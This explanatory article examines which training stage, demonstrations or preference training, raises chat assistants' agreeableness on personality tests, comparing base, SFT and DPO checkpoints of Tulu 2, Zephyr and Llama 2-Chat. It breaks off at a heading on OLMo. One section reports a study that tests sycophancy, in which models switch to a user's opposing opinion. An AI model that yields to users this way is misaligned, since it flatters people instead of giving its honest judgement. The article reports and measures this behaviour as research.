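# Do demonstrations or preference training give chat assistants their agreeable personality?

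## What are the training stages, and what is a trait profile?

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Developers first train a network to predict text, which gives them a base model. They then train the base model further so that it replies to users instead of continuing whatever they typed.

Researchers have given personality tests to both kinds of model. Assistants tend to answer as a kind, dutiful and calm person would, and most score higher on agreeableness than the base models they came from. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) puts the gap at about half a standard deviation, the usual unit for how widely scores spread. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, also found that "alignment tuning" raises agreeableness, along with conscientiousness.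 But their term covers both training the model to imitate example replies and training it on judgements of which reply is better. To find out which procedure raises the score, researchers need to test models partway through training.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Meta's Llama 2 models were trained on two trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but does not converse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who worked on several of the open models below, gives an example. When a large Llama 3.1 base model is given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies the right name, then continues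 with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and remarks about the calendar for 2009. Tulu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

We can use another of Lambert's examples to follow one prompt through all the stages. A user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through and then rest.

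During pretraining, a sentence like the user's might appear in a forum thread, followed by a sympathetic reply, a joke or an advertisement. Training adjusts the model to make each next word slightly more probable, regardless of who wrote it or with what intent.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs the message with a single reply, such as the warm one. This reply is called a demonstration, and the model learns to give each of its words a high probability. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues scored the model only on the words of the answer at this stage, so it did not learn to imitate the user. The blunt reply is absent from SFT, so nothing marks it as worse.

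In preference training, a person or another model compares both replies and marks the warm one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many such judgements are used to train a reward model, a second network that scores the quality of any reply with a single number. The assistant then writes new replies, and training shifts it towards those with high scores. For each of more than a million comparisons, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the model, chose one, and recorded how strongly they preferred it. They judged replies on helpfulness and safety, so any gain in agreeableness would have been a by-product. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as the reference point.

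Many recent models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The panicking user's prompt wouldn't work here, because no program can check whether a consolation is correct. A prompt asking how many 90-second slides fit into a 12-minute talk would work, because a program can check the answer and reward only eight. Developers have since loosened the definition. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a final stage that also includes general chat and prompts without a checkable answer. If a personality score changes during that stage, training on math and code may not be the cause.

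The line between SFT and preference training is also not sharp. Meta's early rounds of RLHF used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and the assistant trains on the answer that the reward model scores highest, much as it would train on a demonstration. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models trained on answers written by the largest one. Rejection sampling still belongs with preference training because preferences determine which answers become training examples.

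### The Big Five, the Dark Triad and what a score means

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and an appetite for new ideas. Conscientiousness is self-discipline, order and diligence. Extraversion is sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness is kindness and cooperation. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low mood, so a calm person scores low on it. The Dark Triad is a separate group of three socially harmful traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness with little empathy). A model's trait profile is its set of scores for traits like these on a specified test.

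Agreeableness is itself a bundle. Lee and colleagues list six facets:

- trust, the expectation that other people mean well
- straightforwardness, or candour
- altruism, a readiness to help at some cost to oneself
- compliance, which means giving way or seeking a compromise in a quarrel
- modesty
- tender-mindedness, or sympathy

Compliance in an assistant does not mean doing whatever the user asks. In one of Meta's demonstrations for Llama 2, a user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast. The reply declines on the ground that deliberately hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable, and offers constructive feedback instead. Choosing that reply would probably make a respondent look more agreeable on most tests, even though it refuses a request.

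Traditional questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, but Lee and colleagues built TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice items, to infer traits from choices in described situations. Each item has four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low. One extraversion item describes a person who walks to clear their head and finds that inviting friends makes the walk sociable instead of peaceful. The options range from walking alone to inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class. The more often a model picks the high-trait options, the higher it scores.

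The measured trait profile can depend on the test. *The Personality Illusion* reports that instruction-trained models score about one and a half standard deviations higher on openness than pretrained ones, while Lee and colleagues found that alignment tuning lowers openness. The studies used different models as well as different methods, and either could contribute to the conflict. Their findings on agreeableness do agree, so that trait is a better candidate for explanation than the whole profile.

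A trait score describes a pattern of answers. Lee and colleagues treat personality as a pattern in behaviour and language, "not as an inner mechanism nor a causal entity", so a high agreeableness score implies nothing about whether a model feels sympathy, or feels anything. It also doesn't imply that the model is consistently kind across situations, because the score is an average over answers that vary considerably. TRAIT puts each short description of a habit into five scenarios, and for 51.9% of the agreeableness descriptions the models split their choices three to two. They were far more consistent on narcissism, where all five choices fell on the same side for 61.2% of descriptions.

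### Three accounts of the agreeable profile

Each account below credits a different training stage and makes predictions about the scores at checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

**Demonstrations set agreeableness.** If nearly every example reply is courteous and patient, a model trained to reproduce these replies will learn the courtesy along with the content. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on a large set of synthetic dialogues and found that it would preface answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They had to filter the demonstrations to remove the habit. A stock phrase is not a trait, but this case shows that a model can pick up a manner of speaking from demonstrations and use it well beyond the questions it suits. On this account, agreeableness should jump between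 the base and SFT checkpoints and then stay roughly constant.

**Preference training sets the trait profile.** Lambert credits SFT with the basic ability to answer in a question-and-answer format, and RLHF with making the answers "reliable, warm, and engaging". He argues that a comparison judges a whole reply and also shows the model what to avoid, which a demonstration cannot do. On this view, the SFT checkpoint should score close to the base model, and scores should rise during preference training. But Lambert is writing about how replies read, not test scores. Preference training could make an assistant's prose warmer even if its multiple-choice answers had already shifted during SFT.

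A chat assistant's agreeable personality may already be available in the base model after pretraining. A base model is trained on text by both kind and unkind writers and can continue text in either voice, so later training may only need to select one. This is close to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, that post-training (everything after pretraining) draws out what the base model already contains. Under the stronger superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which style to use. Lambert rejects this stronger version, citing the large gains in reasoning that later training now brings. He expects even the elicitation theory to hold only where post-training is light compared with what the leading laboratories do. The elicitation theory therefore remains a serious possibility for small open models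 from 2023.

The pretraining account comes in two forms, and they lead to different scores.

| Account | Base checkpoint | SFT checkpoint | Preference-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations set the profile | Lower | Near the final score | Little further change |
| Preference training sets it | Lower | Near the base score | Clear rise |
| Pretraining holds it, and it shows by default | Already high | About the same | About the same |
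| Pretraining holds it, and later stages select it | Lower by default, high when the prompt introduces a helpful assistant | Near the final score | Little further change |

The top and bottom rows differ only in how the base model responds to a suitable prompt. Three ordinary test scores could therefore rule out the preference account and still leave open whether demonstrations create the profile or select it. One way to investigate this is to vary the pretraining data and see whether the scores change. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does part of this by giving TRAIT to base models with different pretraining data. Another is to fine-tune on rude demonstrations. If a model learned rudeness as readily as courtesy, the demonstrations would at least be determining which of the two it adopts.

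Both stages may well contribute, so the useful measure is the share of the total rise in score that occurs by the SFT checkpoint. In a hypothetical case where the base model scores 60, the SFT checkpoint 75 and the finished assistant 80, three quarters of the rise comes before any preference training.

Even that share is hard to interpret, because the stages come in a fixed order. Tunstall and colleagues tried applying DPO directly to a base model, without SFT, and the model failed to learn from the feedback at all. With that recipe, researchers can observe the effect of preference training only after SFT. If traits change only slightly at that point, it might mean that preference training has little effect on them, or that the demonstrations had left little room for improvement.

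### Which families publish the checkpoint in between

All of this requires a public checkpoint from after SFT and before preference training, and many developers do not provide one. Meta's release list for Llama 2 includes the base models and Llama 2-Chat, each at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Touvron and colleagues describe an SFT model and five successive RLHF versions, but the list includes no separate SFT model, and Meta apparently never released one. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 2-Chat therefore measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF.

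Tulu 2 fills much of the gap. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from the same Llama 2 base models and released both the SFT versions, named simply Tulu 2, and the versions after DPO. Zephyr started from a different base model, Mistral 7B, and its developers trained the final model from Hugging Face's SFT checkpoint, *mistral 7b sft beta*. The two families are useful to compare because Ivison and colleagues copied Zephyr's DPO recipe, including its preference dataset, UltraFeedback, but used different demonstrations. If the preference data determined the trait profile, DPO should push both families in much the same direction.

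| Family | Base model | SFT-only checkpoint public? | Later public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | Llama 2 | Apparently not | RLHF |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 2 | Yes | DPO |
| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | Yes | DPO |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 | Yes | DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 Base | Yes | DPO, RLVR |
| Instella-MoE | Instella-MoE base | Yes | DPO, RL |

Newer model families release more checkpoints. *Tulu 3* lists checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR at three sizes, up to 405 billion parameters. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists the same sequence for two versions of Olmo 3, one that reasons at length before answering and one that replies directly. It also offers snapshots from within the SFT stage, which a researcher could use to see whether agreeableness rises in the first few hundred steps or more gradually. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar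 release, from pretraining through reinforcement learning. However, Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a strong Chinese model, has no public base version, so researchers can't compare the assistant with its base model.

Some public base models have already been trained on assistant-style text. Late in the training of the Olmo 3 base models, Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the models for the later stages. A high agreeableness score at that checkpoint could reflect this added data, so it would be weak evidence that ordinary web text produces the profile. They also released checkpoints from before they added the data, so researchers can test the difference directly.

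## Can a base model and a chat model take the same personality test?

Researchers can put the same questions to a base model and a chat assistant, but the two scores may not be comparable. A base model's answers often depend little on the content of the question, and an assistant may decline to answer. Either problem could create a difference in scores unrelated to agreeableness. How serious these problems are depends on the type of test.

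### Self-report questionnaires

On a self-report questionnaire, respondents rate statements about themselves. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", each rated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The longer IPIP-NEO has 300, with 60 for each trait. Agreeing with some statements suggests less of a trait. For example, someone who agrees that they are often rude is probably less agreeable, so the scorer reverses that rating, turning a 5 into a 1, before averaging the ratings into a trait score between 1 and 5.

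Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave both questionnaires to 18 models. For Google's PaLM models, they compared the probabilities of the five ratings as the next piece of text and took the most likely one as the answer, instead of letting the model write a reply. This method works even for a base model that can't hold a conversation. They ran each questionnaire 1,250 times per model, combining 50 short biographies, such as one of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, with five ways of introducing a statement and five wordings of the rating scale.

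Base PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, produced nearly uniform scores. On each BFI trait, its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 runs gave the same score. The biographies made little difference to its scores. Scores from Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, had a more normal spread.

Identical scores could still come from a steady personality, so Serapio-García and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers fitted together. One of their measures was Cronbach's alpha:

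alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − V_items / V_total)

Here k is the number of statements, V_items is the sum of the variances of the individual answers, and V_total is the variance of the total score. If the answers rise and fall together from run to run, V_total is much larger than V_items and alpha approaches 1. If they vary independently, V_total equals V_items and alpha is 0. The researchers required an alpha of at least 0.7. On agreeableness, base Llama 2 scored 0.03, 0.07 and 0.02 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with no improvement from size, while Llama 2-Chat scored 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92. Base PaLM scored 0.67 on agreeableness but −0.55 on conscientiousness, which means its answers tended to move in opposite directions.

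The two questionnaires also gave inconsistent results for the base models. A run that scores high on agreeableness in the BFI should score high on it in the IPIP-NEO too. For base Llama 2, the average correlation between matching traits was about zero at every size, compared with 0.59 to 0.82 for Llama 2-Chat. Tuning raised the correlation less for Mistral 7B, from 0.03 to only 0.28.

These results make a base model's questionnaire score a poor baseline. Suppose a model rates every statement 4, regardless of content. If half the statements are reverse-scored, its average is 3, which looks like moderate agreeableness. SFT might teach the model to take the statements into account, and its score could rise to 4 simply because it had learned to answer questionnaires.

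An average score can still be meaningful when alpha is low. Alpha depends on differences between runs, and a base model could favor kind answers on average while the rest of the variation was noise. Showing the model a few worked answers first might help it with the format, but Serapio-García and colleagues point out that such examples bias the responses. This makes the examples unsuitable when researchers want to measure the model's default tendencies.

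### Refusals

Chat models have a different problem with questionnaires. When Lee and colleagues let eight tuned models write their own answers, the models refused 53.9% of BFI items on average. The rate depended heavily on the model and the prompt template, the fixed wording around each statement. GPT-3.5 refused nothing. Tulu 2 refused a great deal, and its two checkpoints behaved differently:

| Prompt template for the BFI | Tulu 2 after SFT | Tulu 2 after DPO |
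|---|---|---|
| Choose one of five lettered options | 100% refused | 100% refused |
| Answer on a numbered scale, even if unsure | 54.5% | 97.7% |
| Reply only with a number from 1 to 5 | 11.4% | 95.5% |

Under the last template, the SFT checkpoint answered 39 of the 44 statements and the DPO checkpoint answered two, too few to compare their agreeableness. DPO had clearly changed how Tulu 2 responds to questions about itself, but a trait score would not show that change.

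The refusals make some sense. Given a statement about being mean to others, the DPO checkpoint replied that it can't be mean because, as an AI, it has no experiences or emotions. Lee and colleagues suspect that the introspective wording of human questionnaires directly causes the refusals.

Ranking the five ratings by probability gives a result even when the model would refuse to answer, but that result may be a poor guide to how the model normally behaves. If a model would refuse 98 times in 100, the ranking is based on only the remaining 2% of probability.

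### How TRAIT works

TRAIT avoids self-description. Lee and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took 71 statements from existing questionnaires, 44 from the BFI and 27 from the Short Dark Triad.
2. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. Being talkative, for instance, can mean talking a lot or readily starting conversations.
3. For each description, they drew 20 everyday events at random from ATOMIC10×, a database with 6.45 million entries of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 chose the five most relevant and turned each into a situation with a question, which produced 8,000 items, or 1,000 per trait.
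4. GPT-4 wrote the two high and two low options for each item.

As a check, two graduate students with a background in psychology judged whether options from 200 of the items were high or low. Their judgments matched the intended label 97.5% of the time.

In one agreeableness item, Areah feels anxious at a support group and asks the respondent to hold Areah's hands. The high-scoring options are to hold them gently or to take them with a reassuring smile. The low-scoring options are to offer to listen but suggest breathing techniques, or to recommend a stress ball. None of the options is unkind, so a model could score low by being practical.

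The high and low options also differ in wording. In the published agreeableness examples, high options often contain words like "gently", "warm" and "heartfelt", while several low ones begin with "Just". A model that had only learned to favour warm phrasing could score higher. This weakens TRAIT as a measure of how a model would act, but it matters less for studying where an assistant gets its agreeable manner.

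To score an item, Lee and colleagues read off the probability that the model gives to each of the letters A to D. Models may favour a letter regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers present the options in two orders, swapping the positions of the high and low ones, and average the results. Here is the Areah item with invented probabilities:

| Option | First order | Second order | Average |
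|---|---|---|---|
| Hold hands gently (high) | A: 0.40 | B: 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Suggest breathing techniques (low) | B: 0.25 | A: 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Smile and take hands (high) | C: 0.20 | D: 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Recommend a stress ball (low) | D: 0.15 | C: 0.10 | 0.125 |

In the second order alone, the model would choose the breathing advice, partly because it is listed as A. After averaging across the orders, the model's choice is holding hands, and the item counts as one high choice. A model that makes the high choice on 750 of the 1,000 agreeableness items scores 75, and one that chooses at random scores about 50.

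The score counts only the winning option, so a narrow win counts as much as a near-certain one. Training that shifts the probabilities slightly could change the winner on many close items and so change the score a lot, while training that greatly raises the probability of options that were already winning would leave the score unchanged.

### How steady the scores are

Lee and colleagues measured reliability by changing the presentation of each item and counting how often the answer changed. These are their averages for the Big Five across the eight tuned models, as percentages of items:

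| | BFI | IPIP-NEO | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when writing freely | 53.9 | 49.5 | 3.1 |
| Answer differed among three templates | 37.2 | 44.5 | 31.6 |
| Answer changed when option order changed | 62.0 | 62.3 | 33.5 |
| Answer changed after a paraphrase | 22.9 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

TRAIT's main advantages are fewer refusals and less sensitivity to option order. It is just as sensitive to paraphrasing, and nearly a third of its answers still change with the template. But when the researchers told models to be high or low in a Big Five trait, TRAIT scores moved in the right direction in 77.5% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the BFI.

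None of these eight models was a base model, so the table doesn't show how reliable TRAIT is for base models. Their scores under each template suggest it may be unreliable. Base Llama 2's neuroticism score was 34.6 with the first template, 19.9 with the second and 47.1 with the third. The second template lists the options before the situation, and the third drops the instructions and gives only a question, four options and the word "Answer". For Tulu 2 after SFT, neuroticism scores across the same three templates were between 18.1 and 23.1.

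Agreeableness scores can be just as unstable. Google's small Gemma 2B base model scored 52.0, 74.3 and 49.2 across the three templates, and its instruction-tuned version scored 70.5, 73.6 and 67.4. Tuning appears to add about 18 points with the first and third templates but to have almost no effect with the second.

A longer test would not solve this. With 1,000 items, the standard error of a score near 75 is only about 1.4 points, if we treat the items as independent. The choice of template causes more error, at least for base models, so comparisons between checkpoints need several templates. A gap smaller than the spread between templates is weak evidence that the checkpoints differ.

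### Six base models and their assistants

*The Personality Illusion* used the BFI despite these difficulties, along with a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. It compared six open base models with their tuned versions: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The study ran every item three times with each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) and three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. This produced 27 outputs per item.

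The tuned models were more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly. Tuned models also answered more consistently on every trait except agreeableness, where the difference in variability was not significant.

The paper estimates that tuned models are half a standard deviation more agreeable, but it bases this on a regression coefficient that doesn't measure the difference between two averages. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that used the trait scores to predict whether a model was a base model or a tuned one. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, −1.20 for neuroticism and 0.74 for agreeableness, which they read as differences of roughly one and a half, one and one half standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.74 means that if agreeableness rises by one standard deviation while the other traits stay the same, the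 odds that the model is a tuned one multiply by e^0.74, or about 2.1.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 1.44, so the true multiplier could be from 1.03, which is almost no association, to 4.2. The direction of the agreeableness result is easier to believe than its size, especially as the TRAIT results are in the same direction. Some of the base scores may also be mostly noise. This sample includes Mistral 7B, and Serapio-García and colleagues found an alpha of 0.03 for its agreeableness answers on the IPIP-NEO.

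These pairs leave out the SFT checkpoint, so even perfect measurements of them could not show which stage is responsible. If a base model scores 3.2 on agreeableness and its assistant scores 3.8, either stage could account for the rise. SFT might have raised the score to 4.2 before preference training lowered it to 3.8. Pooling six pairs makes the problem worse, because the rise could come from SFT in one family and from preference training in another.

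### Whether the answers predict behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* also casts doubt on models' self-reports. It tested twelve tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again alongside a user's opposing opinion. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophantic. More agreeable people tend to conform more, so models that report being more agreeable should switch more often if their self-reports work as people's do.

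Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, though that is more than the 5% or so expected by chance at the usual threshold. Of the significant links, 52% ran in the direction found in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. The self-reports therefore seem to have some relation to behaviour, but not the one that the trait names suggest. Agreeableness did best, with 62% of its links in the human direction, though the confidence interval included 50%. Among individual models, only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

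The researchers then instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three versions of the instruction, while sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A prompt can evidently change how a model describes itself without changing whether it gives in to a user.

Serapio-García and colleagues found a much closer match. They gave four large tuned models 2,250 persona descriptions, and each model both took the IPIP-NEO and wrote social media posts under every description. Software that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Test scores and ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, higher than the 0.38 reported for people.

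These findings are compatible. The posts measure how a model writes, while the sycophancy and card-game tasks measure what it decides. The personas used for the posts also ranged from extremely low to extremely high on a trait, and the same adjectives shaped both the test answers and the posts, which would raise the correlation. *The Personality Illusion* fitted its trait-behaviour models separately for each LLM, using variation across prompts, temperatures and runs. Tuned models vary little on most traits, which made a link harder to detect. Neither study tested whether a checkpoint that scores higher than its predecessor also behaves more agreeably.

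TRAIT falls between a self-report and a behavioural test. The model chooses what advice to give about an imaginary situation, and its choice has no consequences. Lee and colleagues found that TRAIT scores often differ from the same model's self-reports. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, came closer to observing behaviour, for instance by arguing with a model for five turns to see when it would abandon its opinion. Jeong also compared one base model with its tuned version (Llama 3.1), and treats the comparison as a source of hypotheses.

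Even if test scores only weakly predict behaviour, researchers can use them to compare how training stages change a model's answers. If a developer trains a checkpoint on demonstrations and gives the same test to the model before and after, the training caused any reliable change in the answers. To find out which stage made the assistant kinder in long conversations, or more likely to give way under pressure, researchers would have to measure those behaviours at the same checkpoints.

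A change in TRAIT score is easier to interpret from SFT to preference training than from base to SFT. During SFT, a model may become both more agreeable and better at answering questions, and the score mixes the two. The SFT and preference-trained checkpoints can both already follow the format, though a small change between them could still be an effect of the template.

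## What do the scores show for Llama 2, Tulu 2, Zephyr and OLMo?

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of which stage raises agreeableness by giving TRAIT to Llama 2 7B and the two Tulu 2 checkpoints made from it. The agreeableness score rose by about 23 points during SFT and hardly changed during DPO. They concluded that demonstrations influence a model's personality much more than preference training does. But the paper's appendix also lists scores for Zephyr, whose agreeableness stayed level during SFT and fell during DPO.

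### Tulu 2: almost all of the change comes during SFT

The scores below are averages over the three prompt templates. All four models, including Meta's own Llama 2-Chat, have 7 billion parameters.

| Trait | Llama 2 (base) | Tulu 2 after SFT | Tulu 2 after DPO | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 81.6 |
| Extraversion | 55.1 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 47.2 |
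| Neuroticism | 33.9 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 38.9 |
| Openness | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| Psychopathy | 48.1 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 21.4 |
| Machiavellianism | 42.7 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 29.9 |
| Narcissism | 42.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 19.4 |

In the main text of their paper, Lee and colleagues report that agreeableness changed by +22.9 after SFT and +0.6 after DPO, but these figures come from the first template alone. The averages over all three templates are +22.8 and −0.6, so the conclusion about agreeableness still holds. The choice of template matters more for the Dark Triad. The paper reports that those three traits fell by an average of 81.1% during SFT, but the average drop over the three templates is about 72%.

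The paper's caption for these changes also has the subtraction backwards. It defines the SFT change as Llama 2's score minus Tulu 2's, which would mean that SFT made the model 22.9 points less agreeable, but the scores show a rise.

SFT's share of the total change is the change during SFT divided by the change from the base model to the DPO checkpoint. For agreeableness this is (76.0 − 53.2) / (75.4 − 53.2), or 103%. The share exceeds 100% because the score fell slightly during DPO. The table gives the share for every trait, along with the smallest and largest change that any single template produced.

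| Trait | Change during SFT | Range across templates | Change during DPO | Range across templates | SFT share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.8 | +20.1 to +25.3 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +0.6 | 103% |
| Conscientiousness | +10.2 | +9.4 to +10.8 | +0.1 | −0.9 to +1.9 | 99% |
| Extraversion | −19.8 | −25.2 to −11.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 to +1.6 | 99% |
| Neuroticism | −13.7 | −24.0 to −0.6 | +1.8 | +0.8 to +2.7 | 115% |
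| Openness | −6.0 | −10.2 to +0.4 | −1.3 | −3.4 to −0.1 | 82% |
| Psychopathy | −35.4 | −49.8 to −24.0 | −2.8 | −5.5 to −1.4 | 93% |
| Machiavellianism | −27.8 | −35.4 to −21.2 | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.6 | 96% |
| Narcissism | −32.3 | −37.7 to −29.3 | −1.2 | −3.3 to +0.2 | 96% |

Some of these changes could be noise from the templates. Comparing the checkpoints within each template is a better check than comparing their averages with their standard deviations, because a template that raises both checkpoints' scores equally widens the spread of each but does not affect the difference between the checkpoints.

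Three templates are too few for a proper significance test. As a rule of thumb, we can call a change clear if it has the same sign with all three templates and its average size is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest of the three. By this rule, six of the eight SFT changes are clear, including the one in agreeableness, and none of the DPO changes are.

The changes in neuroticism and openness after SFT do not hold across all three templates. With the second template, neuroticism fell by only 0.6 points, because the base model already scored 19.9. Tulu 2 gives calm answers after SFT with all three templates, but it isn't clear that SFT made it calmer. Openness fell by 8 to 10 points with two templates and rose slightly with the third. The evidence for demonstrations is therefore strong for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and the Dark Triad, and weaker for low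 neuroticism.

Tulu 2's behaviour changed after DPO, even though its scores stayed flat. When Lee and colleagues let the models write free answers to TRAIT items with the first template, refusals rose from 7.2% after SFT to 19.3% after DPO.

### Llama 2-Chat is as agreeable as Tulu 2 but less calm

Llama 2-Chat averaged 76.2 on agreeableness, almost the same as Tulu 2 after SFT. The two differed more on individual templates, with Llama 2-Chat scoring 1.3 and 3.8 points lower on the first two and 5.7 points higher on the third. On all three, Llama 2-Chat scored well above the base model, by 16.3 to 31.0 points.

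The two profiles otherwise differ considerably. Llama 2-Chat scored 38.9 on neuroticism, compared with 20.2 for Tulu 2 after SFT, and it scored higher with every template, by 25.9, 10.9 and 19.4 points. It also scored about twice as high on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and 12 points higher on extraversion. Its neuroticism was higher than the base model's with two templates and lower with the third, so Meta's training as a whole had no clear effect on that trait.

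This suggests that a model can score in the mid-70s for agreeableness without any preference training of its own, because Tulu 2 did so from the same base model. It also suggests that the traits of "the assistant personality" don't always occur together, since two teams can produce equally agreeable assistants that differ widely in how calm their answers are.

But without a score for Meta's SFT checkpoint, the comparison can't show what Meta's demonstrations did. The rise in agreeableness and the gap in neuroticism could each have come from either SFT or RLHF. Tulu 2 after SFT can't stand in for the missing checkpoint, because its developers trained it on different demonstrations.

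### Zephyr: DPO lowers agreeableness and raises neuroticism

Zephyr gives the only other complete sequence of base, SFT and DPO scores in the paper, and its pattern is quite different:

| Trait | Mistral 7B (base) | Mistral 7B after SFT | Zephyr (after DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.2 |
| Extraversion | 41.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Neuroticism | 18.2 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| Openness | 70.6 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
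| Psychopathy | 11.9 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Machiavellianism | 23.4 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| Narcissism | 18.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 |

SFT did not change agreeableness, and DPO then lowered it by 6.5 points. Neuroticism rose by 4.9 points during SFT and by another 16.9 during DPO, so DPO accounts for 78% of the increase. The finished assistant scores higher on neuroticism than base Llama 2. Conscientiousness changed more as it did in Tulu 2. With the first two templates, SFT raised it from 85.5 and 89.0 to 92.6, and DPO then lowered it by only 2.1 and 0.7 points.

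Both of the large DPO shifts appear with every template:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, base | 66.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 |
| Agreeableness, after SFT | 69.5 | 77.7 | 73.8 |
| Agreeableness, after DPO | 66.3 | 69.0 | 66.4 |
| **DPO change** | **−3.2** | **−8.7** | **−7.4** |
| Neuroticism, base | 19.3 | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| Neuroticism, after SFT | 24.7 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
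| Neuroticism, after DPO | 36.6 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| **DPO change** | **+11.9** | **+17.7** | **+21.2** |

By the same rule of thumb, the DPO changes in agreeableness and neuroticism and the 8.4-point fall in openness are all clear. The neuroticism result is the strongest. The agreeableness result is closer to the threshold, partly because agreeableness drops only 3.2 points with the first template. With that template, Zephyr scores level with its base model instead of below it.

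The third template deserves less weight. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the high and low options, the SFT checkpoint switched between high and low on 71.4% of TRAIT items with this template, compared with 30.9% and 24.9% with the other two. Averaging over the two orders removes some of that bias, but many of the resulting choices must be nearly even. The apparent rebound in psychopathy during DPO comes almost entirely from the third template, where the score rose from 3.8 to 20.8, compared with 2 points or less with the other two. The changes in agreeableness and neuroticism don't depend on the third template in this way.

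The Zephyr scores therefore contradict the general claim that preference training has only a marginal effect on personality. Lee and colleagues based that claim on Tulu 2 and did not discuss the Zephyr scores alongside it. It is safer to say that DPO had little effect on Tulu 2's trait profile but a clear effect on three of Zephyr's traits.

Tulu 2 and Zephyr both used UltraFeedback, so the preference data alone doesn't explain the difference between them. DPO lowered agreeableness and openness and raised neuroticism in both, but Tulu 2's scores changed by only 0.6, 1.3 and 1.8 points, roughly a tenth as much as Zephyr's. Changes that small could be noise, so the shared direction may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the data shifted both models' scores in the same direction and something else determined by how much.

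One possible explanation is the version of Zephyr tested. Lee and colleagues used the early alpha release and its matching SFT checkpoint, not the later beta models. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha* reports that the developers removed the "in-built alignment" of the training datasets, which improved the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. That editing might also have affected the trait scores, but checking this would require TRAIT results for a version trained on the unedited data.

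Zephyr also doesn't fully fit any of the accounts of where the agreeable profile comes from. Its base model, Mistral, already scored high on agreeableness, and the score stayed high after SFT, as would be expected if the profile came from pretraining. Preference training then partly undid the profile. None of the accounts predicts this, because in each of them preference training either builds the profile or leaves it alone.

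A similar rise in neuroticism during RLHF would explain why Llama 2-Chat is so much less calm than Tulu 2. But RLHF is a different method from DPO and may not have the same effect, and only Meta could check whether neuroticism rose.

### OLMo and the importance of the starting point

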